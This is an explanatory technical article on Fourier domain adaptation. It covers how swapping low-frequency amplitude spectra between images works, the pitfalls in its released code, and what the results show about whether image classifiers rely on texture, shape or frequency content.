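# Fourier domain adaptation as a test of what image models rely on: texture, shape and frequency content

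## Amplitude, phase, texture and shape

When a neural network labels a photograph "cat", the label may depend on the animal's outline, its fur, or the overall colour and contrast that photographs of cats tend to share. A high score on ordinary photographs does not show which cue the network relies on, because these cues nearly always occur together there. Even a model with a high score fails when the cue it relies on changes. A classifier that depends on fur will go wrong on a hairless cat, and one that depends on the colour cast of its training photographs will go wrong on photographs from a different camera.

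A natural way to test what an image model relies on is to change one property of a picture, hold the rest fixed and see whether the model's label changes. Fourier domain adaptation (FDA) makes this kind of change by replacing the low-frequency amplitudes of one image with those of another. Interpreting the result requires knowing what an amplitude is and what vision researchers mean by texture and shape. Amplitude and phase correspond only partly to texture and shape, respectively.

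### An image as a sum of waves

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform re-expresses the grid as a sum of waves, each one a set of parallel light and dark bands running across the whole picture. Every wave has a spatial frequency (how closely its bands lie together), a direction, an amplitude (how strongly its light bands differ from its dark ones) and a phase (where the bands fall). For an image *W* pixels wide and *H* pixels high, the brightness of the pixel in column *x* and row *y* is

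$$I(x,y)=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{u,\,v}A(u,v)\,\cos\!\left(2\pi\left(\frac{ux}{W}+\frac{vy}{H}\right)+\varphi(u,v)\right)$$

Each pair (*u*, *v*) identifies one wave, with amplitude *A*(*u*, *v*) and phase *φ*(*u*, *v*). The sum runs over every whole number *u* from 0 to *W* − 1 and *v* from 0 to *H* − 1, so it has as many terms as the image has pixels. The amplitudes make up the amplitude spectrum, which some papers call the magnitude spectrum, and the phases make up the phase spectrum. The two spectra together determine every pixel.

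Software usually returns each wave as a complex number. *Style Spectroscope* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022), a Fourier analysis of methods that give one image the style of another, explains that the amplitude is the length of this number and the phase is its angle. For example, 3 + 4*j* has an amplitude of 5 and a phase of about 53 degrees. Because pixel values are real numbers, the waves come in pairs with equal amplitudes and opposite phases, so their imaginary parts cancel when the transform is reversed.

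The unit of spatial frequency is cycles per image, where one cycle is a light band plus a dark band. Brayer's *Introduction to Fourier Transforms for Image Processing* shows a wave with 4 cycles from left to right and 16 from top to bottom, which looks like a set of slanting stripes. In an image 256 pixels wide, the finest horizontal wave has 128 cycles, with light and dark pixels alternating. Low frequencies describe brightness that changes slowly across the image, and high frequencies describe brightness that changes within a few pixels. The tutorial *Fourier transform* illustrates this with a photograph of a squirrel. The smooth grey background is a low-frequency region, and the tail is a high-frequency region because hair and background alternate rapidly there.

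The coefficient at *u* = *v* = 0 describes a "wave" with no cycles, which contributes the same brightness everywhere. Engineers call it the DC term, after direct current, and it equals the number of pixels times the mean brightness. A 256 × 256 image with a mean of 120 has a DC term of 65,536 × 120, or 7,864,320. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), which are usually transformed separately, so it has three DC terms that together fix its average colour.

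Brayer explains that amplitude describes how much of a wave is present and phase describes where it is. If a pattern of 8 vertical stripes slides sideways by half a cycle, the amplitudes stay the same and the phase of the wave changes by half a turn. Shifting a whole photograph also changes only the phases, provided that pixels pushed off one edge re-enter at the opposite one. The amplitude spectrum of a cat photograph therefore contains no record of where in the frame the cat is.

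By Parseval's theorem, which Jin and colleagues use in their analysis, the sum of the squared amplitudes determines the sum of the squared pixel values. Without the DC term, which sets the average, the squared amplitudes give the variance of the brightness, a common measure of contrast. Average colour and overall contrast, the last of the three cues in the cat example, therefore depend only on the amplitude spectrum, while outline and fur are harder to assign to amplitude or phase.

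### Exchanging the amplitudes of two photographs

The best-known evidence on what amplitude and phase each contribute to an image comes from Oppenheim and Lim (1981), *The Importance of Phase in Signals*. They computed the amplitude and phase spectra of two photographs, combined the phases of each with the amplitudes of the other, and inverted the transform to produce two hybrid images. Each hybrid looked most like the photograph that had supplied its phases. In FDA terms, this is a full amplitude swap, because it replaces the amplitudes at all frequencies, including the high ones.

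They also set all amplitudes to one while keeping the phases, and many features of the original stayed identifiable. When they instead kept the amplitudes and set all phases to zero, nothing recognisable remained. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) had already described such an amplitude-only image as a small bright region near the origin on a dark background. The region is bright because zero phase gives every wave a crest at the same corner point, where the waves add up. Combining the original phases with the average amplitudes of five unrelated pictures produced a more natural-looking image than setting all amplitudes equal.

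Oppenheim and Lim offered an informal explanation. An edge or line appears where many waves line up, and the phases determine where that happens. Photographs have strong low frequencies and weak high ones, so setting all amplitudes equal boosts the high frequencies relative to the low, which sharpens edges without moving them. Oppenheim and Lim regarded none of the justifications they reviewed as general or conclusive.

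For images, Oppenheim and Lim relied on printed examples that readers could judge by eye, and did not record viewers' answers. Vision scientists have since reported the same effect. Wichmann (2003), in *Phase Information and the Recognition of Natural Images*, gives the example of a picture with a tank's phases and a flower's amplitudes, in which people usually see a tank. Wichmann and colleagues (2006) call the outcome invariable and attribute it to the similar amplitude spectra of most natural images, in which amplitude falls off roughly as one over the spatial frequency. On this account, exchanging the amplitudes of two photographs does little damage because each receives amplitudes much like its own.

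That explanation also means the result may not hold when two images have very different amplitude spectra, and for some images it reverses. *Amplitude swapping*, the documentation page for a program that performs the exchange, notes that phase dominates in general but that amplitude can dominate in textures whose amplitudes are concentrated at a few frequencies. *Different symmetries, different mechanisms*, a study of how people see regular patterns, exchanged spectra between patterns and random noise. When a pattern repeated its motif only twice, its structure was visible in the hybrid with its phases. As the number of repeats grew, the structure became easier to see in the hybrid with its amplitudes. Woven cloth is a plausible everyday example, since a few strong waves are enough to reproduce the weave.

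Even among natural scenes, the relative weight of amplitude and phase seems to depend on the image. Thomson, Foster and Summers (2000) came to this conclusion in *Human sensitivity to phase perturbations in natural images* after reviewing the earlier experiments. In their own demonstrations, the same degree of phase scrambling was obvious in one photograph and invisible in another.

Amplitudes carry information even though viewers of a hybrid recognise the image that supplied the phase. *The role of low-level image features in the affective categorization* reports an experiment in which people sorted briefly shown scenes by emotional content. Their accuracy dropped markedly when the scenes had swapped amplitudes, although amplitude information by itself helped them very little. A simple statistical classifier given only the amplitude spectra told disgusting or gruesome pictures from neutral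 ones with 70 to 75 per cent accuracy, well above chance. So a machine can pick up a signal in the amplitudes that people hardly use, and human reactions to a hybrid cannot show whether a given neural network does so.

### Texture, shape and shape bias

The terms texture and shape come from a different line of work. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, meaning the repeated local pattern of a surface, which looks much the same in every patch. Examples include fur, brickwork and a page of print. The paper also counts a picture crammed with bottles as a texture, although a single bottle is an object.

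Shape is the spatial arrangement of an object's contours and parts, including contours inside the silhouette, such as the line of a cat's jaw against its chest. Local shape refers to the contours within a small region, such as one ear, and global shape refers to the arrangement of the whole object. A texture can contain local shapes, as the crowd of bottles does.

To test whether classifiers rely on shape or texture, Geirhos and colleagues used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made these images by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. A simpler test would be to remove the texture and show the classifier silhouettes, but they point out that networks tend to do badly on any image unlike those in their training set, so a failure on silhouettes may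 reflect unfamiliarity more than a need for texture. The cue-conflict set had 1,280 images in 16 everyday categories. The researchers made them only from object and texture pictures that all four tested networks had classified correctly, so a network that answers "elephant" to the hybrid had recognised the original cat.

The score for such a test is the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{number of shape answers}}{\text{number of shape answers}+\text{number of texture answers}}$$

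Suppose a network sees 100 cue-conflict images and gives the shape class for 60, the texture class for 20 and some other class for the remaining 20. Its shape bias is 60 / (60 + 20), or 75 per cent. Because the calculation leaves out the other answers, a network with 6 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 92 others also has a shape bias of 75 per cent, even though it recognised neither the shape nor the texture in 92 of the images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore show, next to each bias, the share of trials on which the answer matched either the shape or the texture.

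They claimed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet favour texture over shape, whereas people do the reverse. A convolutional network applies small filters across the whole image to build its answer. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, here with 1,000 classes. The claim uses the definition of texture just given, which does not involve amplitude or phase.

Amplitude and phase correspond only partly to texture and shape. A texture, like the amplitude spectrum, has no particular location, and a strictly regular texture is captured largely by its amplitudes. But fur is less regular, and its hairs are fine edges, which depend on phase because they form where waves line up. Thomson and colleagues note that natural images convey very little local structure when their phases are fully randomised and their amplitudes are left unchanged. Swapping the amplitudes of a cat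 photograph with those of a photograph of something else may therefore preserve much of the fur as well as the outline. If a network still classifies the image as a cat, it could be using either.

### Testing a trained model and training a new one

Researchers use altered images in two ways, which support different conclusions. In a test-time intervention, they take a trained network, keep its weights fixed, alter the input or some quantity inside the network, and compare the new output with the original. Any difference comes from the alteration, so the comparison is direct evidence about what that network depends on.

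Training a network on altered images changes its weights and so produces a different network. Geirhos and colleagues used altered images for both testing and training. They used cue-conflict images to test networks that others had already trained on ordinary photographs. For training, they built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicts the class in these images, so a network trained on them has to use other features. They made the training and test images with different style-transfer methods so that a network could not score well on the test merely by having adapted to the quirks of one method.

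Work on amplitudes is also divided between training and inference. FDA was first used in training, to prepare a model for images from a new source. In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, Yıldırım (2026) contrasts such uses of amplitude exchange with intervening at inference, while a trained network is producing an answer, and exchanges amplitudes inside networks with fixed weights.

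Measuring how much a network relies on amplitude requires altering the amplitudes of its input images and recording its answers. Training a second network on photographs with exchanged amplitudes does not measure the first network's reliance. If the second network copes better with fog, the first may have relied on amplitude, but the additional variety in the training images might have helped for some other reason.

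## How to swap the low-frequency amplitudes of two images

Fourier domain adaptation began as a way to reuse labels. In *FDA*, Yang and Soatto (2020) wanted to train a network for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. Video games provided plenty of labelled street scenes, but the network had to work on photographs of real streets without any labels for them. A network trained only on game images tends to do poorly on photographs.

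Earlier methods for closing this gap often trained extra networks, such as one to restyle the game images and another to tell the two kinds of image apart. Yang and Soatto instead gave each game image the low-frequency amplitudes of a randomly chosen photograph and trained on the result, which raised segmentation scores on real streets. The game image's labels still applied because the swap did not change its phases, so its objects stayed in the same positions.

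Yang and Soatto regarded low-level amplitude as a nuisance, meaning something that alters the input but should not alter the answer. The camera's sensor and the lighting strongly affect the amplitude spectrum, but they do not determine whether an object is a vehicle or a person. Changing the contrast or smoothly remapping the colours does not change what the objects are either. A network may fail on images with this kind of variation if its training images lacked it. Yang and Soatto argued that there is no need to make a network learn to ignore something people already know is irrelevant.

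Later evidence suggests that phase, as well as amplitude, carries information about an image's domain. Saito and Hotta (2025), in *Domain Generalization through Attenuation of Domain-Specific Information*, passed 300 game images and 300 ImageNet photographs through a trained network and counted how often an image's nearest neighbour, by the network's features, came from the other collection. Complete mixing would give a share of about 0.5. The share was 0.19 for images rebuilt from amplitudes alone and 0.10 for images rebuilt from phases alone, so the phases separated the collections more sharply. However, the game's street scenes and the ImageNet photographs also differ in what they depict, and the phase result may reflect that more than differences in camera or lighting.

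### The procedure

The swap takes a source image and an amplitude donor of the same size and treats each colour channel separately:

1. Compute the Fourier transform of both images.
2. Separate each coefficient into its amplitude and its phase.
3. Replace the source's amplitudes with the donor's inside a window of low frequencies, and keep the source's amplitudes everywhere else.
4. Combine the new amplitudes with the source's phases.
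5. Invert the transform to obtain the swapped image.

For the wave at frequency (*u*, *v*), steps 3 and 4 of Yang and Soatto's procedure amount to

$$A_{\text{new}}(u,v)=M_\beta(u,v)\,A_{\text{donor}}(u,v)+\bigl(1-M_\beta(u,v)\bigr)\,A_{\text{source}}(u,v),\qquad \varphi_{\text{new}}(u,v)=\varphi_{\text{source}}(u,v)$$

The mask *M*<sub>β</sub> is 1 inside the window and 0 outside it. Yang and Soatto call the donor the "target" in both their paper and their code.

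The window is a rectangle around the DC term. Most software outputs the DC term in a corner of the array and the low frequencies in all four corners, because an index *u* above half the width stands for the negative frequency *u* − *W*. Programs therefore usually shift the array first to put the DC term at the centre. The window then covers frequencies from −β*H* to β*H* vertically and from −β*W* to β*W* horizontally.

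### An example with four pixels

A row of four pixels is enough to show the arithmetic. The source is (4, 2, 0, 2) and the donor is (1, 5, 9, 5). The donor is brighter, with a mean of 5 compared with 2, and has twice the contrast. The brightest pixel is first in the source and third in the donor.

The source's Fourier coefficients are 8, 4, 0, 4 and the donor's are 20, −8, 0, −8. The first number in each list is the DC term, which is four times the mean. The second and fourth are a mirrored pair that describes the first harmonic, a wave with one cycle. A minus sign means a phase of half a turn, so the donor's wave peaks where the source's is at its trough. Dropping the phases gives the donor's amplitudes, which are 20, 8, 0, 8.

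Swapping only the DC term gives the source the coefficients 20, 4, 0, 4. Inverting the transform produces (7, 5, 3, 5), which is the source with 3 added to every pixel. Swapping the first harmonic as well gives 20, 8, 0, 8 and the pixels (9, 5, 1, 5). This row has the donor's brightness and contrast but the source's layout, with the brightest pixel still first.

The third coefficient is zero in both rows, so it causes no problem here. If the donor's amplitude there were nonzero, that wave would need a phase from the source, which has none, and the software would supply an arbitrary one. This can happen when the source image is a single flat colour or contains large exact symmetries.

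### How far the window reaches

Yang and Soatto released their code in two versions, one for NumPy, a general numerical library, and one for PyTorch, a neural-network library. Both are listed in *『论文笔记』FDA* (2023), a Chinese-language blog post about the paper. Each computes a half-width *b* by multiplying β by the image's shorter side and rounding down. The NumPy version then swaps (2*b* + 1)² coefficients in each channel, while the PyTorch version swaps (2*b*)². For square images the results are:

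| Image size | β | Half-width *b* (cycles per image) | Coefficients, NumPy | Share of spectrum, NumPy | Coefficients, PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 0.01 | 2 | 25 | 0.05% | 16 |
| 224 × 224 | 0.05 | 11 | 529 | 1.1% | 484 |
| 224 × 224 | 0.09 | 20 | 1,681 | 3.4% | 1,600 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.05 | 1 | 9 | 0.9% | 4 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.09 | 2 | 25 | 2.4% | 16 |

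A 224 × 224 channel has 50,176 coefficients, so even the largest of these windows leaves most of them unchanged, though the ones it changes are usually among the strongest. At 32 × 32 pixels, a β of 0.01 changes only the DC term in the NumPy version, which shifts only the average colour. The same setting changes nothing in the PyTorch version, so every model would appear perfectly stable in a test that used it.

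A given β covers roughly the same share of the spectrum at any image size, apart from rounding, but it reaches more cycles per image as the size grows. A β of 0.09 reaches 2 cycles at 32 pixels, 20 at 224 and 46 at 512. Yang and Soatto note that β is not measured in pixels and conclude that its choice does not depend on image size. However, the outline of a cat that fills the frame occupies much the same cycles per image at every resolution, so the same β alters more of that outline in a larger image. A report of a swap test should therefore give *b* and the image size along with β.

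Although the paper's text gives β = 1.0 as the value that replaces all the amplitudes, β = 0.5 is already enough under its mask formula, because frequencies run only from minus half the image's side to plus half. The documentation for *FDA*, a version of the swap in the widely used image library Albumentations, accordingly limits β to the range from 0 to 0.5.

In the NumPy version, values of β above 0.5 can swap the wrong coefficients without raising an error. With β = 1.0 and a 224-pixel image, the window starts at index −112, which Python counts from the end of the array, so the function swaps only a quarter of the spectrum. With β = 0.51, it swaps four coefficients, all near the highest frequencies. For a full amplitude swap, replacing the entire amplitude array without using the window is safer.

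At β = 0, the mask formula still includes the central coefficient and the NumPy version replaces the DC term, although the paper's text says this setting leaves the source unchanged. Passing the source through the transform and its inverse without a swap gives an unaltered control image.

### Non-square images and other traps in the code

For non-square images, the released code differs from the published formula. The formula scales the window's height with the image's height and its width with the image's width. The code calculates *b* from the shorter side and uses it in both directions, so the window is always square.

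Yang and Soatto trained on images 1,024 pixels wide and 512 high. At β = 0.09, the formula gives a window of 185 × 93, or 17,205 coefficients, while the NumPy code gives 93 × 93, or 8,649. Both windows include vertical waves as short as about 11 pixels. The formula's window has the same limit horizontally, but the code's stops at about 22 pixels, so the code changes less of the fine detail in that direction. With the code, even β = 0.5 leaves about half of the spectrum unchanged on such an image. Counting the amplitudes that differ before and after the swap shows which window a program uses.

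The NumPy code also needs the colour channels to come first in the array, as in 3 × 224 × 224, but many image loaders put them last. Given a 224 × 224 × 3 array, the function treats the colour axis as a spatial dimension, uses 3 as the length of the shorter side, and gives each row of pixels the average brightness of the donor's corresponding row. This produces horizontal streaks, again without an error message.

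The NumPy window is symmetric around the DC term, but the PyTorch window includes frequency −*b* and leaves out +*b*. Yang and Soatto state that swapped images contain only real values, which is true only if both members of each mirrored pair of frequencies receive the same amplitude. Along the −*b* edge of the PyTorch window, one member of a pair gets the donor's amplitude and the other keeps the source's. When a program takes the real part, it in effect averages the two amplitudes.

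The blog post also reports that the listed PyTorch code fails in newer releases, which handle Fourier transforms differently, so most users will have to rewrite it. Two checks catch many mistakes in a rewrite. Swapping an image with itself must return the same image up to rounding error, and the imaginary part of the inverse transform must be close to zero before the program discards it.

### Choosing β

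In their figures, Yang and Soatto found that a larger window makes the swapped image look more like the donor but also adds visible artefacts. They increased β until the artefacts became obvious, and kept it at or below 0.15. At 224 pixels, that limit is 33 cycles per image, or 4,489 coefficients. They write that the image "approaches the target image" as β rises, but this can apply only to colour and contrast, because the layout still comes from the source's phases.

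The artefacts arise because a smooth part of a picture, such as a clear sky, stays smooth only if many waves cancel there. That cancellation depends on both the source's amplitudes and its phases. With the donor's amplitudes, the waves no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder appears as blotches or faint bands. Smooth regions are therefore the first place to check, with several donors and at full size, because a thumbnail hides the finer bands.

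Another way to set β is to search for the values that give the best accuracy. In *Feather-Light Fourier Domain Adaptation in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Zakazov, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2022) worked with networks that outline the brain in scans but lose accuracy when the scans come from an unfamiliar machine. They left each trained network unchanged and gave every new scan the low-frequency amplitudes of scans from the familiar machine. They tried many values of β on a separate set of scans and kept those that gave the best accuracy. This is suitable for restoring accuracy, but it would bias a test of what a model relies on, because it selects the window that harms the model least. A test should fix several values of β in advance and report the results for all of them.

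Zakazov and colleagues thought some artefacts were inevitable and tried to limit them by choosing donors similar to the scan. They were already averaging each result over seven donors. Selecting similar donors raised the mean score across six pairs of machines from 0.67 to 0.69, on a scale where 1 is a perfect outline. On the pair with the worst mismatch, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.57. Similar donors would also reduce artefacts in a reliance test, but they would make the change in amplitude smaller. It helps to record how much the amplitudes inside the window changed, because an unchanged prediction means little if they barely changed.

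By default, the Albumentations transform draws β at random between 0 and 0.1, picks a random donor from the list it receives, and alters only half of the images. These defaults are sensible for training, but for a test the user has to fix β, set the probability to 1 and record which donor went with which source.

### Normalisation, colour and image size

Most networks take images with the training set's average colour already subtracted. The swap has to come before this subtraction. Yang and Soatto worked on pixel values from 0 to 255, citing numerical stability. A more concrete problem is that subtraction can make the DC term negative, as the four-pixel example shows.

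Suppose the training average is 3. Subtracting it turns the source into (1, −1, −3, −1), with a mean of −1, and the donor into (−2, 2, 6, 2), with a mean of 2. The source's DC term is now −4, which has an amplitude of 4 and a phase of half a turn. Replacing that amplitude with the donor's 8 and keeping the phase gives a DC term of −8. Inverting the transform and adding back the 3 gives (3, 1, −1, 1). The mean has fallen from 2 to 1 even though the donor is brighter than the source, whereas the correct order raised it to 5.

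Dividing all pixel values by 255 does no harm, since they stay non-negative. Some pipelines also standardise each image by its own mean and contrast. If that step follows the swap, it removes the donor's average brightness, so that part of the change never reaches the network. The array that enters the network therefore needs inspecting as well as the picture on the screen.

Colour should be checked separately. The source takes on the donor's average colour, and it can also gain local tints because the amplitudes of the three colour channels change by different factors. For example, a grey wall can acquire pink and green patches that were in neither photograph. These tints are easy to see when the source is black-and-white and the donor is colourful.

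Whether such tints matter depends on the task. Saito and Hotta, who weaken low frequencies instead of swapping them, apply the same factor to all three channels because grass and pavement can have similar shapes and differ mainly in colour. A tester can separate colour from the rest by swapping only the amplitudes of a brightness channel. A common mistake is to load the donor and source images with libraries that order the channels differently, which exchanges red and blue.

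The donor must also match the source in size. A Fourier coefficient grows with the number of pixels, so the DC term of a 112 × 112 donor is a quarter as large as that of a 224 × 224 image of the same brightness. Swapping this term into the larger source without rescaling turns a donor mean of 120 into a mean of 30, which makes the picture nearly black. An older version of Albumentations, documented in *Domain Adaptation functional transforms*, rejects images of different shapes. According to the current documentation, the library accepts a smaller donor as long as the window fits inside it, so the sizes may differ even if the code runs without an error.

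Resizing the donor to match the other image before the swap preserves the number of cycles per image. However, it stretches the donor's patterns if the proportions differ, and shrinking without blurring first can turn fine patterns into false coarse ones. Cropping changes the number of cycles per image, because a crop half as wide contains half as many cycles of the same pattern. It is cleanest to resize and crop both images to the network's input size, swap the amplitudes, and then normalise. Before any clipping, each channel of the output should have exactly the donor's mean. Comparing these means reveals a wrong size, a wrong channel order or a mean subtracted too early.

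### Ringing, clipping and borders

The window's sharp edge can leave ripples alongside strong contours, called ringing. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that cutting off frequencies abruptly is the same as blurring the image with a kernel that has endless ripples. A Gaussian mask avoids them because it falls off gradually. Saito and Hotta saw ringing when they removed low frequencies with a box shaped like the FDA window, and they switched to a Butterworth filter, another gradual mask. *Family Matters* (2025), a study of networks that adapt during use, zeroes up to 20 per cent of an image's frequencies and describes the ringing at that level as mild.

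These works concern removing frequencies, and a swap usually changes the spectrum less abruptly. It multiplies each source coefficient in the window by the ratio of the donor's amplitude to the source's and leaves the coefficients outside unchanged. If the two amplitude spectra are similar near the edge of the window, the ratio there is close to 1, so the jump at the edge is small and causes little ringing. If the donor is a foggy scene and the source is sharp, the jump is large.

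The FDA equation also works with a gradual mask. In the form that Saito and Hotta use, with *r* the distance from the DC term and *r*<sub>0</sub> the chosen cutoff,

$$M(r)=\frac{1}{1+(r/r_0)^{2N}}$$

The gradual mask mixes the two amplitudes equally at the cutoff, and a larger *N* makes the transition steeper. The drawback is that the swap no longer ends at a definite frequency. The mask also does not remove the blotches in smooth regions, because the ratios inside the window remain irregular. Zakazov and colleagues kept the sharp edge but made the window circular. A square window with a half-width of 20 cycles reaches 28 cycles along its diagonals, while a circular one reaches 20 in every direction.

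Ripples from the cutoff run parallel to strong edges at a recognisable spacing, about 11 pixels when *b* = 20 in a 224-pixel image. A tester who finds them can repeat the test with a gradual mask. If the model's outputs change only with the sharp mask, the ripples are more likely to be the cause than the donor's amplitudes.

Swapping amplitudes can also push pixel values out of the valid range. If a source channel has a mean of 100 and the donor channel has a mean of 200, swapping the DC term alone adds 100 to every pixel, so a pixel at 190 becomes 290, above the maximum of 255. The functions in the released code do not clip such values, but Albumentations does. Without clipping, the network receives brightness values that no 8-bit photograph can have, and saving the image in 8-bit format may turn 290 into 34, which leaves a dark speck in a bright area.

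Clipping prevents the specks but undoes part of the swap. Flattening the brightest areas lowers the mean below the donor's, erases detail in those areas and adds new high frequencies at their edges. A model might then fail because a white dog has merged with a white background. The tester should record the share of pixels in each image that fall outside the range before clipping. For pairs with a large share, recomputing the amplitude spectrum after clipping shows how much of the donor's spectrum survived, and the tester can exclude those pairs by a rule set beforehand.

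The last problem comes from the image's border. The discrete Fourier transform treats an image as one tile of a repeating pattern, in which the top edge touches the bottom and the left edge touches the right. A landscape with a bright sky and a dark road therefore has an abrupt step where the road meets the next tile's sky. This step isn't part of the scene, but it adds to the amplitudes of waves that run from top to bottom, including the low-frequency amplitudes, and the swap copies those into the source image.

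The source's original amplitudes and phases together keep the brightness step between opposite edges exactly at the border. After a swap, the amplitudes no longer match the phases, and brightness from the top can spill into the bottom rows, or from the left side into the right. Comparing a strip about 10 pixels wide along each edge with the same strip in the source shows whether this has happened. One remedy is to extend both images by mirror reflection so that opposite edges match, then swap the amplitudes and crop back to the original area. The extension doubles the width and height, so *b* must also double to reach the same level of detail. The crop will no longer have exactly the donor's mean, and the size and channel-order check must come before cropping.

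## What the swap changes in an image

Even when a swap is free of ringing, clipping and border effects, the tester still has to work out which visible properties the donor's amplitudes changed. Amplitude corresponds to style or texture, and phase to content or shape, in some images but not in others. Many papers equate them, but the equation is a poor guide to what the small windows of ordinary FDA do. If it held, a model whose answers stayed the same after the swap would not need texture.

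Researchers disagree about which part of the spectrum holds texture. *PhaseCLIP* (Catal, Gumus and Ünlü, 2026), a method for classifying aerial and satellite photographs, assigns "texture and contrast statistics" to the whole amplitude spectrum and spatial structure to the phase spectrum. *Frequency Spectrum Augmentation Consistency for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the image by frequency, linking low frequencies to "color and style" and high frequencies to "texture and edge". *Generalized Category Discovery under Domain Shift* (Feng and Ge, 2025), following earlier work, places style in "the low-frequency and amplitude components" and meaning in the phases.

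The choice of wording can change the conclusion. Suppose a small-window swap leaves a classifier's answers unchanged. In Catal and colleagues' terms, the swap changed the texture, so the classifier apparently did not need it. But Liu and colleagues would describe the texture as still present in the image, in which case the result doesn't show whether the classifier needs it.

### Amplitude and pairs of pixels

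The squared amplitudes contain exactly the same information as the image's autocorrelation. To compute the autocorrelation, one lays a copy of the image over the original, shifts it by *s* columns and *t* rows with wrap-around at the edges, multiplies each pixel by the one now lying over it, and adds up the products. For every shift, the result is

$$R(s,t)=\sum_{x,\,y} I(x,y)\,I(x+s,\,y+t)=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{u,\,v}A(u,v)^2\cos\!\left(2\pi\left(\frac{us}{W}+\frac{vt}{H}\right)\right)$$

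The right-hand side contains no phases, so two images with the same amplitudes have the same *R* at every shift, however different they look. If *R* is large at a shift of eight columns, pixels eight columns apart tend to be bright or dark together, as in stripes that repeat every eight pixels. Statisticians call quantities like *R* second-order statistics because each product involves two pixels.

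Two different images can have the same Fourier amplitudes. The rows (3, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, 0) both have a mean of 1.5, amplitudes of 6, 2, 2, 2 and an autocorrelation of 12, 8, 8, 8, but the first is a bright dot on a dark ground and the second is a dark dot on a light ground. Similarly, turning any photograph into its negative shifts every wave by half a turn without changing its amplitude. A Dalmatian's coat and its negative, white spots on black, therefore differ in amplitude only at the DC term.

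Telling the two coats apart takes statistics that combine three or more pixels, and these, like edges, depend on the phases. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) state in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* that, in a collection of images where no position is special, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels and the phases affect only the higher-order correlations. Small patches cut from a texture roughly meet this condition.

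Phase also helps to determine how a texture is coloured. Style-transfer programs often describe style by a Gram matrix. Each entry takes two channels of a network's internal feature map, multiplies them position by position and adds up the products. Jin and colleagues rewrote the entry for channels *c* and *d* as

$$G_{cd}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{u,\,v}A_c(u,v)\,A_d(u,v)\,\cos\bigl(\varphi_c(u,v)-\varphi_d(u,v)\bigr)$$

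When *c* and *d* are the same channel, the cosine is 1 and only the amplitudes remain. Every other entry also depends on the phase differences between channels. The same algebra applies to the red and green channels of a photograph. If both channels have identical stripes, the picture shows yellow and black bands. Shifting one channel's stripes by half a cycle turns the bands red and green, although no amplitude has changed.

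So style, as style-transfer researchers measure it, involves phase as well as amplitude. It also extends beyond low frequencies. Jin and colleagues showed that several widely used style-transfer methods apply the same transformation to every frequency of the feature map except zero.

### Textures that amplitude can reproduce

For some surfaces, the amplitudes are enough to reproduce their appearance. In *Micro-Texture Synthesis by Phase Randomization*, Galerne, Gousseau and Morel (2011) made new textures by taking a sample, adding a random angle to the phase of every wave and inverting the transform. The output has the sample's amplitudes but none of its layout. They added the same random angles in all three colour channels to preserve the phase differences between channels and avoid false colours. Before randomising the phases, they removed the brightness step at the sample's border, which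 would otherwise have produced strong horizontal and vertical waves across the whole picture.

A micro-texture is a texture that looks the same after this treatment. Galerne and colleagues regenerated pebbles, wet sand and several kinds of water waves from a single high-resolution landscape. They report that observers usually find the copies equivalent to the originals, but give no counts. The method also worked on many samples of fabric, painted wall and straight-grained wood. The idea that pairwise statistics might suffice for texture is old in vision science. *Random phase textures*, by Galerne, Gousseau and Morel, connects their method to simplified versions of two of Béla Julesz's early theories of how people tell textures apart.

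Galerne and colleagues also report that randomizing the phases ruins brick walls, cracked bark, wood with knots, foliage with visible leaves and strictly periodic patterns. It also ruins samples whose grain runs in different directions in different places, because the method mixes those directions across the whole image. They call most of these macro-textures, and the boundary between micro-textures and macro-textures depends on viewing distance. Roof tiles survive the treatment when photographed from afar but not close up. By the same reasoning, a cat's fur may be a micro-texture in a distant shot and a macro-texture in a close-up portrait, even though both pictures have the label "cat".

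A repeating layout produces strong peaks in the amplitude spectrum, so the amplitude of a brick wall records the spacing of the bricks, though not each individual brick. Liu, Gousseau and Xia (2016), in *Texture Synthesis Through Convolutional Neural Networks and Spectrum Constraints*, demonstrated this with a program that starts from random noise and adjusts it until its statistics match those of a sample. When they matched only the correlations between a trained network's feature channels, the output had convincing local detail, but the rows of bricks lost their order. Matching the sample's amplitude spectrum as well restored the order of the bricks and of a checkerboard. It only partly improved the windows of a building, and it could not reproduce the small elements of one very complex pattern.

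This result also counts against equating amplitude with texture, because the amplitudes supplied the regular arrangement of the bricks. Most people would call that arrangement shape or structure, since it concerns where parts lie relative to one another. The network's feature statistics supplied the local surface.

### Cotton and lace

If texture consisted only of Fourier amplitude, a network could not tell two textures apart once their amplitudes matched. Ricci and colleagues tested this on photographs of cotton and lace from a collection of material textures. They reduced the photographs to greyscale patches of 8 × 8, 16 × 16 or 32 × 32 pixels and trained small two-layer networks, with 30 hidden units each, to output 1 for cotton and −1 for lace. They kept a fifth of the patches for testing and averaged every result over eight random starting points.

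They prepared three versions of the patches. They left the first unchanged. In the second, they set every amplitude to one, which leaves only phase information. In the third, they left the cotton patches unchanged and gave each lace patch the amplitudes of a cotton patch, so the two classes had the same amplitudes and differed only in phase.

The networks learned to separate cotton from lace in the matched set, and they did so much sooner than in the set with flat amplitudes. Ricci and colleagues plot test accuracy over training but state no final percentages, so these are the only firm results. They are enough to refute the equation of texture with amplitude for these materials, because cotton and lace are textures by any ordinary definition and phase alone distinguishes them.

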